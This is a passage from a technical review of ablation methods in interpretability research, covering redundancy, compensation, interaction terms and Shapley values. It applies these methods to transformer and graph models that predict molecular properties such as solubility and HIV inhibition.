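| Loss from ablating A | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Loss from ablating B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The solubility column alone does not distinguish the two heads. Subtracting the average loss on the other two properties from the solubility loss gives −0.01 for head A and 0.11 for head B. Ablating head A does general damage, probably because later layers need its output to process the string. Head B is selective for solubility among these three properties. If ablating a head harmed performance on solubility and heavy-atom count but not on the random-weight score, that head would most likely carry information about molecule size.

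Solubility might be the most fragile of the three properties, in which case many ablations would produce head B's pattern. The best answer to this objection is a third head whose ablation harms heavy-atom counting but leaves solubility intact, because fragility alone cannot produce both patterns. An easier check is to ablate random heads from the same layer and compare the losses across the three properties.

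Lipophilicity is a tempting comparison because it is another standard benchmark, but it is a poor one. Karnysheva and colleagues point out that the same substructures matter for both properties, in opposite directions. Carboxylic acids raise solubility and lower lipophilicity, while aromatic rings do the reverse. The general solubility equation makes the connection explicit:

$$\log S \approx 0.5 - 0.01\,(T_m - 25) - \log P$$

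*S* is the solubility in moles per litre, *T*<sub>m</sub> the melting point in degrees Celsius, and *P* the ratio of a compound's concentration in octanol to that in water. For liquids the melting-point term is zero. A head that carries information about polar groups should matter for both solubility and lipophilicity, so worse predictions of both after ablation don't count against that interpretation. If ablating a head worsens predictions of solubility but not lipophilicity, the head might carry information about something like melting point.

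The sign of an ablation's effect is slightly more informative than its magnitude. Ablating a polarity head should move a molecule's predicted solubility and lipophilicity in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect a scrambled string to do so consistently. However, ablating a head that tracks molecule size would also move them in opposite directions, because adding carbons to a chain lowers solubility and raises lipophilicity. The two benchmarks also contain different molecules, and their test sets have only one in common. About 90% of the lipophilicity compounds have an aromatic ring that includes an atom other than carbon, compared with 10% to 15% in ESOL. Measuring each effect on its own test set therefore compares different kinds of molecules as well as different properties.

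### Scaffold splits and measurement noise

How a dataset is split can change which heads look necessary. In a random split, most test compounds share a scaffold with training compounds, so a head that identifies the scaffold helps the model reproduce the typical solubility of compounds with that scaffold. In a scaffold split, the test scaffolds are absent from training, and the same head may contribute nothing. Comparing the two splits requires two fine-tuned models, whose heads may differ for other reasons. It is cleaner to hold out some scaffolds entirely, hold out a few random compounds with the remaining scaffolds, and measure the effect of ablation on both groups in one model. If ablating a head worsens predictions only for compounds whose scaffolds appeared in training, that suggests the head helps the model recall the typical solubility for those scaffolds.

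Scaffold splits also change the mix of notation. Kang and colleagues assigned the largest scaffold groups first, so common scaffolds went to the training set and rare ones to the test set. If the software puts all ring-free compounds into one group, as is common, that group is large enough to end up in the training set. Every test string then contains ring digits, and a head that matches those digits will appear more important than it would on ESOL as a whole.

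Comparisons across properties need the same kind of split for each property. In the study by Kenneth and colleagues, lipophilicity had a random split and solubility a scaffold split, so a difference between the two could come from the property or the split. Small subsets can be uneven even when they are random. In the ESOL split that Karnysheva and colleagues used, about 7.5% of validation compounds have a log solubility near −8, compared with at most 2.5% in the training and test sets. Heads chosen on that validation set will tend to be ones that matter for very insoluble molecules.

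Measured solubilities contain errors, while heavy-atom counts do not. If the error in a measurement is unrelated to what the head does, it does not bias the change in mean squared error, but it adds scatter. For noise with standard deviation σ, the additional standard error is

$$\frac{2\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i^2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 log units and an ablation changes the predictions by 0.2 on average (root mean square). With 113 compounds, the additional standard error is 0.019, which gives a margin of ±0.037. This change in the predictions adds only 0.04 to the mean squared error, so measurement noise alone could almost hide it.

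Noise also makes an ablation's effect on RMSE look smaller. If the intact RMSE is 0.60 and σ is 0.5, the error relative to the true solubilities is 0.33. An ablation that adds 0.04 to the squared error raises the observed RMSE by 0.03, but raises the error relative to the true values by 0.06. A head that damages both tasks equally would seem to harm heavy-atom counting more than solubility prediction. The loss in *R*² largely avoids this problem because it uses the change in squared error.

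When labels or predictions are poor, the change an ablation causes in a model's predictions can be almost unrelated to the change in their accuracy. Kang and colleagues compared pairs of molecules on a dataset of drug clearance, the rate at which the body removes a compound. Their fragment explanations closely followed the model's predicted differences (rank correlation 0.906), but the predicted differences barely followed the measured ones (0.197). An ablation on such a task could show convincingly that a head drives the predictions, while the change in error would be close to chance.

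## When other components compensate or interact

Suppose ablating a head in the solubility model leaves the RMSE at 0.60, the interval for the change in RMSE is narrow and around zero, and the code has passed every check. The head may still contribute to the intact model's predictions, because other components may already hold the same information or change their output once the head is ablated.

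### Two misleading results

In the first case, heads A and B in layer 5 both signal that a molecule contains a hydroxyl group. Each writes a value of 1 (*a* and *b*) in the same direction of the residual stream, and two neurons in the next feed-forward block cap the total:

$$\min(1,\,a+b) = \max(0,\,a+b) - \max(0,\,a+b-1) \qquad (a, b \ge 0)$$

If nothing else reads that direction, zeroing either A or B alone leaves the capped signal at 1 and the RMSE unchanged. Zeroing both reduces the signal to 0 and raises the RMSE by 1.0. This is redundancy, since both heads supply the same signal and neither changes its output when the other is zeroed.

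In the second case, a head in layer 9 directly contributes 0.8 to the predicted log solubility of a compound. When the experimenter ablates it, the prediction falls by only 0.2, because heads in later layers change their output and make up 0.6. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure such compensation as the difference between two changes in the output:

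$$\text{compensation} = d_{\text{total}} - d_{\text{direct}} = -0.2 - (-0.8) = 0.6$$

An ordinary ablation produces the total change. The direct change is what happens if all later components keep their outputs from the intact run.

Recording the other components' outputs before and after the ablation distinguishes the two cases. B's output stays the same in the first case, while the later heads' outputs change in the second. Both ablations correctly measure necessity, but neither measures how much the component contributes to the intact model. Kadem and Zheng point out that Jacovi and Goldberg's tests of faithfulness assume that removing A has the same effect whether or not B is present, an assumption that often fails in neural networks.

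### Interaction terms and Shapley values

The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their single effects:

$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

For the redundant heads, this is 1.0 − 0 − 0 = 1.0, so all of the damage belongs to the pair.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the joint damage among the components. It considers every order in which the experimenter could remove them and averages the additional damage each one causes when its turn comes. For a set *N* of *k* components,

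$$\varphi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(k-|T|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[\Delta(T \cup \{i\}) - \Delta(T)\big]$$

Heads A and B can be ablated in two orders. In either order, ablating the first head causes no damage and ablating the second adds 1.0. Averaging over the two orders gives each head a Shapley value of 0.5, and the two values add up to the joint damage.

The Shapley value corrects the impression that the heads do nothing, but it hides how they work together:

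| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| The heads act independently | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both heads are needed | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A researcher should therefore report the interaction alongside the Shapley values.

The loss function can create an interaction where the network has none. Suppose the intact model is exactly right, and each of two heads adds 0.3 to every prediction. Removing one gives a mean squared error of 0.09, and removing both gives 0.36. The interaction is 0.18, although the network merely adds the two contributions. In general, when the changes in prediction *d* add up exactly, the interaction in mean squared error is

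$$I_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_i d_i^{A}\, d_i^{B}$$

Calculating the interaction from each molecule's prediction first, and only then from the error, shows which part comes from the network.

An exact Shapley calculation requires measuring the effect of ablating every subset of heads. The 12 heads of one layer have 4,096 subsets, which take about eight minutes to run on the 113 test compounds at 1,000 molecules per second. All 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Averaging each head's effect over 1,000 random removal orders takes about 4.5 hours. But in half of the steps, at least half of the heads have already been removed, so the result depends heavily on how a badly damaged model behaves.

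### Why single-component rankings fail

Ablating one head at a time ranks the two redundant heads as the least important, below a head whose removal raises the RMSE by 0.01. Someone who then removed the two lowest-ranked heads, expecting no loss of accuracy, would raise the RMSE by 1.0.

Interactions can make an important head in GPT-2 rank low under ablation. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence. They ablated each head by replacing its activity with activity from an altered sentence, and restored it by putting its original activity back while the model ran on the altered sentence. They prove that the ablation effect equals the restoration effect plus an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Restoring one of the "name mover" heads, which copy the right name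 to the output, raised the score by 2.575, the largest restoration effect of any head. The interaction was −2.281, so the head's ablation effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth.

Ranking heads by restoration can miss some that rank highly by ablation. Nine heads in the circuit help detect that a name occurs twice. They rank between 2nd and 26th by ablation, but only one of them is in the top 26 by restoration. Restoring them one at a time has almost no effect because the heads that use their output are still running on the altered sentence.

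The interaction also depends on how different the two inputs are. It vanishes if the later computation is linear, and otherwise tends to grow with the change in the head's activity and in the activity that bypasses it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small on a grammar task where the two sentences differ in one word, but 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the name task with very different sentences. For a solubility model, this favours pairs of molecules that differ by a small edit, such as acetaminophen and its fluorine analogue, over randomly chosen donors, though the results support a narrower claim.

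A component's effects along different paths can also cancel out. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, traced all 16,384 paths from one neuron to the output of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The neuron was very active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Its paths were still strong, and their positive and negative totals were similar to those in cases where the neuron's net contribution was large.

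### When removing more does less damage

Removing several components can have a smaller effect than removing just one of them. The simplest reason is that their effects cancel, which can happen even if the components don't interact. If head A raises a prediction by 2.0 and head B lowers it by 1.5, removing A lowers the prediction by 2.0, while removing both lowers it by 0.5. In one transformer trained on SMILES, removing a bracket-tracking head alone does more harm than removing it along with the components around it.

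In GPT-2 small, cancellation of separate effects is not enough to explain the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name circuit, the 118 heads outside it, and all 144 together. The scores are drops in the model's margin between the right name and the wrong one:

| Heads ablated | Drop in margin |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

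If the effects were additive, ablating both the circuit and the heads outside it would lower the margin by 6.19, but the actual drop is about 2.5 smaller (an interaction of about −2.5). The outside heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but they push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit is ablated, so ablating them too raises the margin by about 1.08. Ablating both lowered the margin less than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few unusual sentences cannot account for the interaction.

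The same doubt applies to a null result from ablating a whole layer. If ablating all of layer 7 in a solubility model does not worsen its predictions, individual heads in that layer may still have large effects that offset one another.

### How compensation happens

In 2019, Michel and colleagues found that ablating most attention heads one at a time had little effect, which is consistent with redundancy or compensation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B on a dataset of factual statements and found that later layers compensated. They named this the Hydra effect.

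Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For many heads in late layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, which indicates that the rest of the model compensated. This compensation was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that a single explanation was unlikely. Three mechanisms have the most evidence.

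A backup head does little until another head is missing. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. But heads labeled as backups don't all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were gone, and that another switched from harming the answer to helping it. Three others had about the same effect with or without the main heads, so they were already contributing before the main heads were removed.

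**Rescaling by normalization.** Removing a head often shrinks the residual stream, so that normalization magnifies what remains. Let *S* and *S*′ be the sizes that the normalization step divides by before and after the ablation. For a linear readout and a single scale at all tokens, Rushing and Nanda's formula becomes

$$d_{\text{total}} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,y_0 + \frac{S}{S'}\,d_{\text{direct}}$$

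where *y*<sub>0</sub> is the intact prediction without the readout's constant. Suppose *y*<sub>0</sub> is −4.0, the head lowers the prediction by 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.05. Removing the head raises the prediction by −0.20 + 0.525 = 0.325 instead of 0.5, so rescaling hides about a third of the effect. If the head had raised the prediction by 0.5, its removal would lower it by 0.725. In a regression model, then, rescaling masks heads that push in the same direction as *y*<sub>0</sub> and exaggerates those that push against it.

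Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect in language models. This rescaling depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the residual stream shrank in 91% of cases when the output was replaced with a resampled value, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

**Feed-forward blocks that counteract a head.** Some feed-forward neurons partly cancel the output of an earlier attention head. If the head adds 0.8 to a prediction and the neurons respond by subtracting 0.6, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the prediction falls by only 0.2. In Llama-7B, for instance, the most active compensating neuron of the 11,008 in the layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Which neurons compensate depends on the input.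 For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

### A reaction, or opposition that was already there

The second case, with its direct contribution of 0.8 and measured drop of 0.2, therefore has two explanations:

| | Head, intact | Later components, intact | Head, ablated | Later components, ablated | Change in prediction |
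|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later components step in | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Later components stop opposing | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensation in general is the release of opposition that exists before any ablation. They asked four language models whether short statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied this signal in steps rather than only deleting it, going from its normal value (a dose λ of 1) through neutral (0) to the value for the opposite statement (−1). At each step, they measured how much a later component supported the correct verdict.

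A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found roughly straight lines:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so they support the verdict more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91.

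A component whose contribution depends linearly on the signal can also look like a dormant backup. With *E*<sub>0</sub> = 0.3 and γ = −0.3, the component contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.3 when the signal is neutral and 0.6 when it is reversed. An experimenter with only the intact and ablated runs would think that a dormant backup had switched on.

The evidence covers one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But swapping a signal for its opposite does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does, so the two figures do not directly conflict.

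Interactions can also be small. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of heads in the name circuit by setting both heads' outputs directly, which prevents the later head from reacting to the earlier one. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest deviation within a typical run was 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but a comparison with control heads was inconclusive because most of their interactions were close to numerical noise. Most of the interaction between such heads may therefore come from one head changing the other's output, which this design prevents.

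### Non-additivity in single-cell models

The nearest measurements to chemistry come from models of gene expression. Kendiukhov asked how far single-component patching effects in such models fall short of, or exceed, the effect of the whole. The starting point is the residual between the total effect and the sum of the single effects *m*<sub>i</sub>, reduced by a margin for measurement error:

$$R = \mathrm{TE} - \sum_i m_i, \qquad A = \max\big(0,\; |R| - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(R)\big)$$

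*A* is a lower bound on the non-additivity. In a hypothetical layer of the solubility model, ablating all 12 heads together has an effect of 0.30, the effects of ablating each head alone sum to 0.12, and the standard error is 0.03. *R* is then 0.18 and *A* is 0.12, which is 40% of the total effect.

Kendiukhov applied this to 16 pairs of archived runs from three tissues. The bound was above zero in 10 of them, and its median was 72.5% of the total effect. The analysis also derives the gap between a component's single effect and its Shapley value. Leaving out measurement error,

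$$m_i - \varphi_i = -\sum_{|S| \ge 2,\; i \in S} \frac{\mu(S)}{|S|}$$

where μ(*S*) is the part of the effect that appears only when the experimenter ablates the whole set *S*. For the redundant heads, μ is 1.0 and the gap is −0.5, as calculated above. Kendiukhov then asked which comparisons of the form "component 1 matters more than component 2" would survive a bias of the size observed. On average, only 6.7% of pairs did, and 0.3% if the bias was three times as large.

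Sixteen pairs of runs are a small sample, and Kendiukhov calls for validation at larger scale. The residual *R* measures interaction only if the components in the sum together carry the whole effect, since any omitted route also adds to *R*. It can also look large relative to the total effect when positive and negative contributions cancel, making that total small. It does not identify which components interact. These results make it plausible that redundancy contributes to the null results for Geneformer's regulatory heads, but they do not establish it.

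*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes tests of sparse-autoencoder features in pairs. In all 20 pairs from shared biological pathways, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects, with a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74. Ablating two interchangeable heads together does more damage than the sum of their single effects, so this result instead resembles the third row of the earlier table, where the second ablation has less left to damage.

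### Testing for compensation and interaction

None of these problems calls for a new kind of model access, only for more runs. For the 144 heads and 113 test compounds of the solubility model, the costs are as follows:

| Measurement | Ablated runs | Time at 1,000 molecules per second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of every head | 144 | 16 seconds |
| One group of heads and 100 random groups | 101 | 11 seconds |
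| Cumulative ablation in one order | 144 | 16 seconds |
| 500 random pairs | 500 | 57 seconds |
| Every other head after removing three | 142 | 16 seconds |

To measure a head's direct effect, the experimenter saves every later component's output from the intact run, then ablates the head while holding those outputs at their saved values. Doing this once with the normalization scales fixed and once with them free shows how much of the compensation comes from rescaling. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, compensation may be masking the head's contribution. A small direct effect doesn't show that the head is unimportant, because a head that matches ring digits may work entirely through later layers. Freezing only a few suspected components while the head is ablated can identify the source of the compensation. If the drop grows from 0.2 to 0.8, those components were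 compensating for 0.6 of it.

Ablating several heads together tests whether they share a function. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images. Ablating a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B changed many answers, and for 85.5% of these, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Some of this apparent redundancy arises because counting changed answers misses smaller effects. Single ablations still moved the underlying scores by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads were making partial contributions.

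*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy in a language model by ablating ten attention heads, both together and one at a time. For one kind of sycophancy, the effect of ablating them together was 0.963 times the sum of their individual effects. For two other kinds, it was 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum. The study measured effects as KL divergence, which behaves like a squared error for small changes, so a ratio near 1 does not prove that the heads act independently.

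To ablate heads as a group, the experimenter has to decide which ones belong together. Attention maps can help with this, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) derives groups from the weights by working out which heads read what other heads write. Ablating one such group in GPT-2 revealed redundancy that single-head tests had missed. Even when ablating a group lowers performance, some of its heads may not matter. Components outside the group may also compensate for its loss, so unchanged performance does not show that the group is unused. Ablating larger groups pushes the model further from its normal states, so random groups of the same size are essential as controls.

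Cumulative ablation removes heads one at a time to produce a dose-response curve. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ranked heads on one set of problems, removed them cumulatively on another, and compared the results with those from removing five random sets of heads of each size. A sudden jump in the curve can mark the removal of the last head that could compensate for those already removed. The jump does not show that this head is more important than the others, since the order of removal determines which of two redundant heads appears responsible.

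Random pairs are best for estimating how common interactions are. If none of 500 random pairs of heads interact, the true share is probably below 0.6%, but there could still be up to about 60 interacting pairs among the 10,296. Testing all pairs of heads takes only 19 minutes, so sampling makes more sense for neurons, where testing all 679 million pairs would take almost two and a half years.

The most targeted method is to remove a set of heads *P* first and then ablate each remaining head *u*:

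$$\text{growth}_u = \Delta(u \mid P \text{ removed}) - \Delta(u)$$

In the redundant pair, removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 1.0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used a version of this score, based on the squared size of the change in output, to separate the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 from other heads. It achieved an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model. The AUC fell to 0.40 when the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were missing, not only on the amount of damage.

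The method needs a good first set of components, which single ablations can't identify when every effect is zero. Attention maps or direct effects are better ways to choose that set. The method can also stop too early. If any one of three heads is enough to preserve the model's performance, removing one or two of them has no effect, and their role becomes visible only when all three are removed.

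## What ablation has shown in property-prediction models

Researchers have rarely ablated the internal components of trained property predictors. The clearest case is *DARTS-GT*, in which Shruti Sarika Chakraborty and Peter Minary zeroed the attention heads of graph transformers one at a time. No comparable study appears to exist for ChemBERTa, Uni-Mol (a transformer pretrained on three-dimensional molecular structures) or Graphormer (a graph transformer whose attention accounts for the shortest path between two atoms).

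Much of what chemistry papers call ablation is retraining. *BiScale-GTR* (2026), which describes a graph transformer that works on molecular fragments, removes three kinds of structural information from the attention formula in turn, but pretrains a new model from scratch each time. *Enhanced Graph Transformer with Serialized Graph Tokens* (2026) likewise compares separately built variants. It reports that two new modules together improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains, which is an interaction between design choices rather than between parts of one trained network.

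*Exploring Sparsity in Graph Transformers* (2023) comes closer to a causal test. Its pruning method scores each head by how sensitive the model is to masking it, then removes the lowest-scoring heads. It includes a mechanism to protect valuable heads from early removal. The method is meant to shrink the model, not to explain what each head does. The paper also calls heads redundant when their attention matrices are similar, but two heads with identical attention can still add different vectors to the residual stream.

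Work on MoLFormer's toxicity predictions still relies on attention maps. In *Task-Specific Sparse Feature Masks for Molecular Toxicity Prediction with Chemical Language Models* (2025), attention within one molecule falls on a bromine atom for one kind of toxicity and on a negatively charged oxygen for another. Ablating the heads that produce these patterns would show whether either prediction depends on those heads.

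### Zeroing heads in graph transformers

Chakraborty and Minary compared three designs. In a standard graph transformer, queries, keys and values all come directly from the atom vectors. In every layer, GPS also runs a graph neural network, which passes information along bonds, in parallel with the attention heads. DARTS-GT puts the graph network inside attention, where it supplies the keys and values, and an automated search chooses the type of graph network for each layer. Zeroing a DARTS-GT head therefore removes bond information along with learned attention, as in MAT, while zeroing a GPS head leaves the graph network intact.

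Their main small-molecule test used MolHIV, a set of 41,127 compounds labelled by whether they inhibit HIV. The DARTS-GT model for this task has eight layers of four heads. For each head *h* and each test molecule *i*, they set the head's output to zero before the output matrix, with dropout off and no retraining, and recorded the change in loss. They call it head deviation:

$$\delta_{h,i} = \ell\big(f_{h \leftarrow 0}(x_i),\, y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

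The paper's equation has "log" where its algorithm and explanation have the loss. Chakraborty and Minary summarized each molecule with two numbers and reported the median of each over the test set, rather than averaging δ over the test molecules, which would give the head's ablation effect.

Specialization is the standard deviation of head deviation across all heads:

$$\mathrm{Spec}_i = \mathrm{std}_h\big(\delta_{h,i}\big)$$

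A high value means that some heads matter much more than others for that molecule. Focus measures whether the most important heads attend to the same atoms. For the *k* heads with the largest δ, let *N*<sub>p</sub> be the 10% of atoms that receive the most attention from head *p*. Focus is the average overlap between these sets:

$$\mathrm{Focus}_i = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{p<q} \frac{|N_p \cap N_q|}{|N_p \cup N_q|}$$

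The default is *k* = 5. A MolHIV molecule with 17 atoms, for which they used four heads, shows how the measures work. Each head's set contained a single atom, so Focus is simply the share of the six pairs of heads that picked the same one:

| Model | Largest δ | Specialization | Atoms picked by the top four heads | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS-GT | 0.016 | 0.00288 | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 0.333 |
| GPS, sparse attention | 0.0003 | 0.0000739 | 9, 9, 9, 14 | 0.5 |
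| GPS, dense attention | 0.00000000487 | 0.00000000101 | 10, 10, 7, 11 | 0.167 |

Sparse attention connects only bonded atoms, while dense attention connects every pair of atoms. In the dense GPS model, ablating any single head changes the loss by at most five billionths. If the model ran in 32-bit arithmetic, a change that small is about the size of a rounding error, so the order of the "top four" heads could be arbitrary. The focus score is still 0.167, which looks normal.

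The medians over the MolHIV test set were:

| Model | Specialization | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS-GT, sparse | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Standard, sparse | 0.000634 | 0.533 |
| GPS, sparse | 0.000044 | 0.573 |
| GPS, dense | 0.000091 | 0.111 |

DARTS-GT had the highest Specialization, about twice that of the standard transformer and 28 times that of sparse GPS. Chakraborty and Minary conclude that it is easier to tell which heads drive a prediction in DARTS-GT. The published version of GPS was more accurate, with a ROC-AUC of 0.788 against 0.777 for DARTS-GT. The standard transformer with sparse attention scored 0.758.

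GPS therefore predicts well even though removing any one of its heads barely changes the loss on a typical molecule. Its predictions may depend mostly on the parallel graph network, a possibility that Chakraborty and Minary raise about such hybrids in general. The remaining heads could also compensate when one is removed. Ablating all the GPS heads together would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results cover only single heads.

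### What the two scores leave out

The published medians do not identify any head that the HIV predictor depends on. The paper reports neither the average effect of ablating each head nor the ROC-AUC after an ablation. Specialization can't substitute for these measurements because it does not reflect the average effect. If ablating any head raised the loss by 0.5, Specialization would be zero, just as it would be if ablation had no effect.

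Specialization also depends on the number of heads. Chakraborty and Minary gave the three designs different numbers of layers to keep their parameter counts similar, and the standard transformer for MolHIV has at least 15 layers. If one head has a deviation of δ and all the others have none, specialization is 0.17δ in a model with 32 heads and 0.13δ in one with 60. In that scenario, the difference in depth explains some, but not all, of DARTS-GT's twofold lead over the standard transformer.

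A larger problem is that only about 3.5% of MolHIV compounds are active, so the median describes inactive compounds that the model already classifies confidently. An ablation that raises the predicted probability of activity for an inactive compound from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the loss by 0.01, while one that lowers it for an active compound from 0.2 to 0.1 increases the loss by 0.69. A head essential for recognizing active compounds could therefore have almost no influence on the median. Separate results for the two classes would be more informative.

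Sparse GPS has the highest Focus on MolHIV and the lowest Specialization. Under the paper's guidelines, that combination indicates a clear attribution to particular atoms. But agreement among heads is evidence about the prediction only if removing those heads changes it. Focus also uses ablation to choose the heads but attention weights to choose the atoms. Masking those atoms would test the attribution directly.

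There may also be an error in how Focus handles sparse attention. The paper ranks atom *j* by the sum of the attention weights on the edges that lead to it. In the paper's own formula for sparse attention, the softmax makes exactly those weights sum to one:

$$\sum_{i:(i,j)\in E} s_{ij} = 1$$

Every atom with a neighbour would then receive the same score, and rounding or atom order would decide which ones rank highest. That could make heads agree for no chemical reason, and the sparse models do have Focus values about five times as high as those of dense GPS. The published code may use a different sum from the printed formula, so the code is worth checking before relying on the sparse values.

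All the head deviations come from zero ablation, which is especially problematic if the model uses batch normalization, one of the two options the paper mentions. After training, batch normalization subtracts a stored average that includes the head's usual contribution. Setting the head to zero makes that average wrong for every molecule, so later layers receive a shifted input. Chakraborty and Minary describe head deviation as direct evidence of functional necessity, but their results support necessity only under complete removal. Mean ablation of the same 32 heads would show how much of each effect comes from this shift.

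The ablations also lacked matched controls. Specialization compares heads with one another, but it mixes all layers and ignores the size of each head's output. The paper also ranks heads separately for each molecule and reports the top deviation on that same molecule, so chance inflates the largest values. These problems don't invalidate the ablations, which show exactly how the loss changes for a given trained model and molecule when a head's output is set to zero. But inferring the head's role from that change is doubtful.

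### Attention and importance in peptides

The paper's best-known finding is that visually prominent attention is not a reliable sign of importance. This finding comes from a different dataset, Peptides-Struct, which contains 15,535 peptides averaging 151 atoms each. The models predict several properties of the peptides' three-dimensional shape. The loss is the mean absolute error, which averages about 0.25 over the test set.

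Chakraborty and Minary examined one peptide of 209 atoms in detail. The head label gives the layer and the head, both counted from zero:

| Model | Head | Attention pattern | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | L0, H0 | Concentrated, mostly on one atom | 0.317 |
| GPS | L0, H2 | Spread widely | 0.113 |
| Standard | L0, H0 | Spread widely | 0.262 |
| Standard | L2, H1 | Concentrated on one atom | 0.188 |
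| DARTS-GT | L1, H1 | Spread widely | 0.228 |

In GPS, the head with concentrated attention matters more, while in the standard transformer the head with widely spread attention does, so neither pattern identifies the more important head in both models. The paper uses visual prominence differently for each model. For GPS it means a heatmap with colour all over, and for the standard transformer it means a dark heatmap with a single bright column. The contrast between the heads' effects is also milder than the text suggests. Chakraborty and Minary call the second GPS head's effect minimal, but at 0.113 it is over a third of the largest effect.

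Their supplementary test is more systematic. For every test peptide, they computed the rank correlation between the entropy (spread) of each DARTS-GT head's attention and its head deviation. The median correlation was 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.437 across peptides. On the typical peptide, then, heads with spread-out attention were slightly more important. (The paper's discussion has the signs the wrong way round.)

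The model has only two layers of four heads, so each peptide's correlation between entropy and importance comes from eight points. Even if the two were unrelated, correlations from eight points would have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Most of the observed variation could therefore be noise, though Chakraborty and Minary take it as proof that the relationship differs fundamentally from one peptide to the next. The weak median correlation is sounder evidence, and it agrees with the language-model research that Kadem and Zheng review, where heads with readable patterns are often dispensable. Chakraborty and Minary do not report the same correlation for MolHIV.

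### Removing a whole block, with and without retraining

A study of a different type of network shows how much retraining can change the result of an ablation. In *Towards Faster and More Compact Foundation Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Ghunaim, Villa and colleagues (2025) tried to shrink JMP-L, a graph network with 160 million parameters that predicts energies and the forces on atoms. It has six interaction blocks, and the readout receives all their outputs side by side. A score based on activity multiplied by gradient suggested that the last two blocks contributed least, so they removed blocks from the end.

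The table gives the average error in predicted force, in meV/Å, on the four pretraining datasets:

| Version | OC20 | OC22 | ANI-1x | Transition-1x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six blocks | 17.0 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 12.7 |
| Last block removed | 39.1 | 45.7 | 220.0 | 48.5 |
| Last block removed, then briefly retrained | 19.8 | 25.8 | 30.1 | 16.0 |

The middle row is equivalent to a zero ablation because the last block feeds only the readout, so removing the readout's first-layer weights for that block has the same effect as setting the block's output to zero. The error on ANI-1x, a set of small organic molecules, rises almost tenfold. The trained model therefore relied on a block that the gradient score had ranked among the least important.

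Retraining on less than 1.5% of the pretraining data, with the original model as a teacher, repaired most of the damage. Ghunaim and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on separate tasks, five blocks did as well as six even without this retraining. They reasonably conclude that JMP-L is larger than it needs to be for many tasks, even though the original model relied on its last block. The method helped less with EquiformerV2, a transformer with 31 million parameters.

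### Property directions in MoLFormer and SMI-TED

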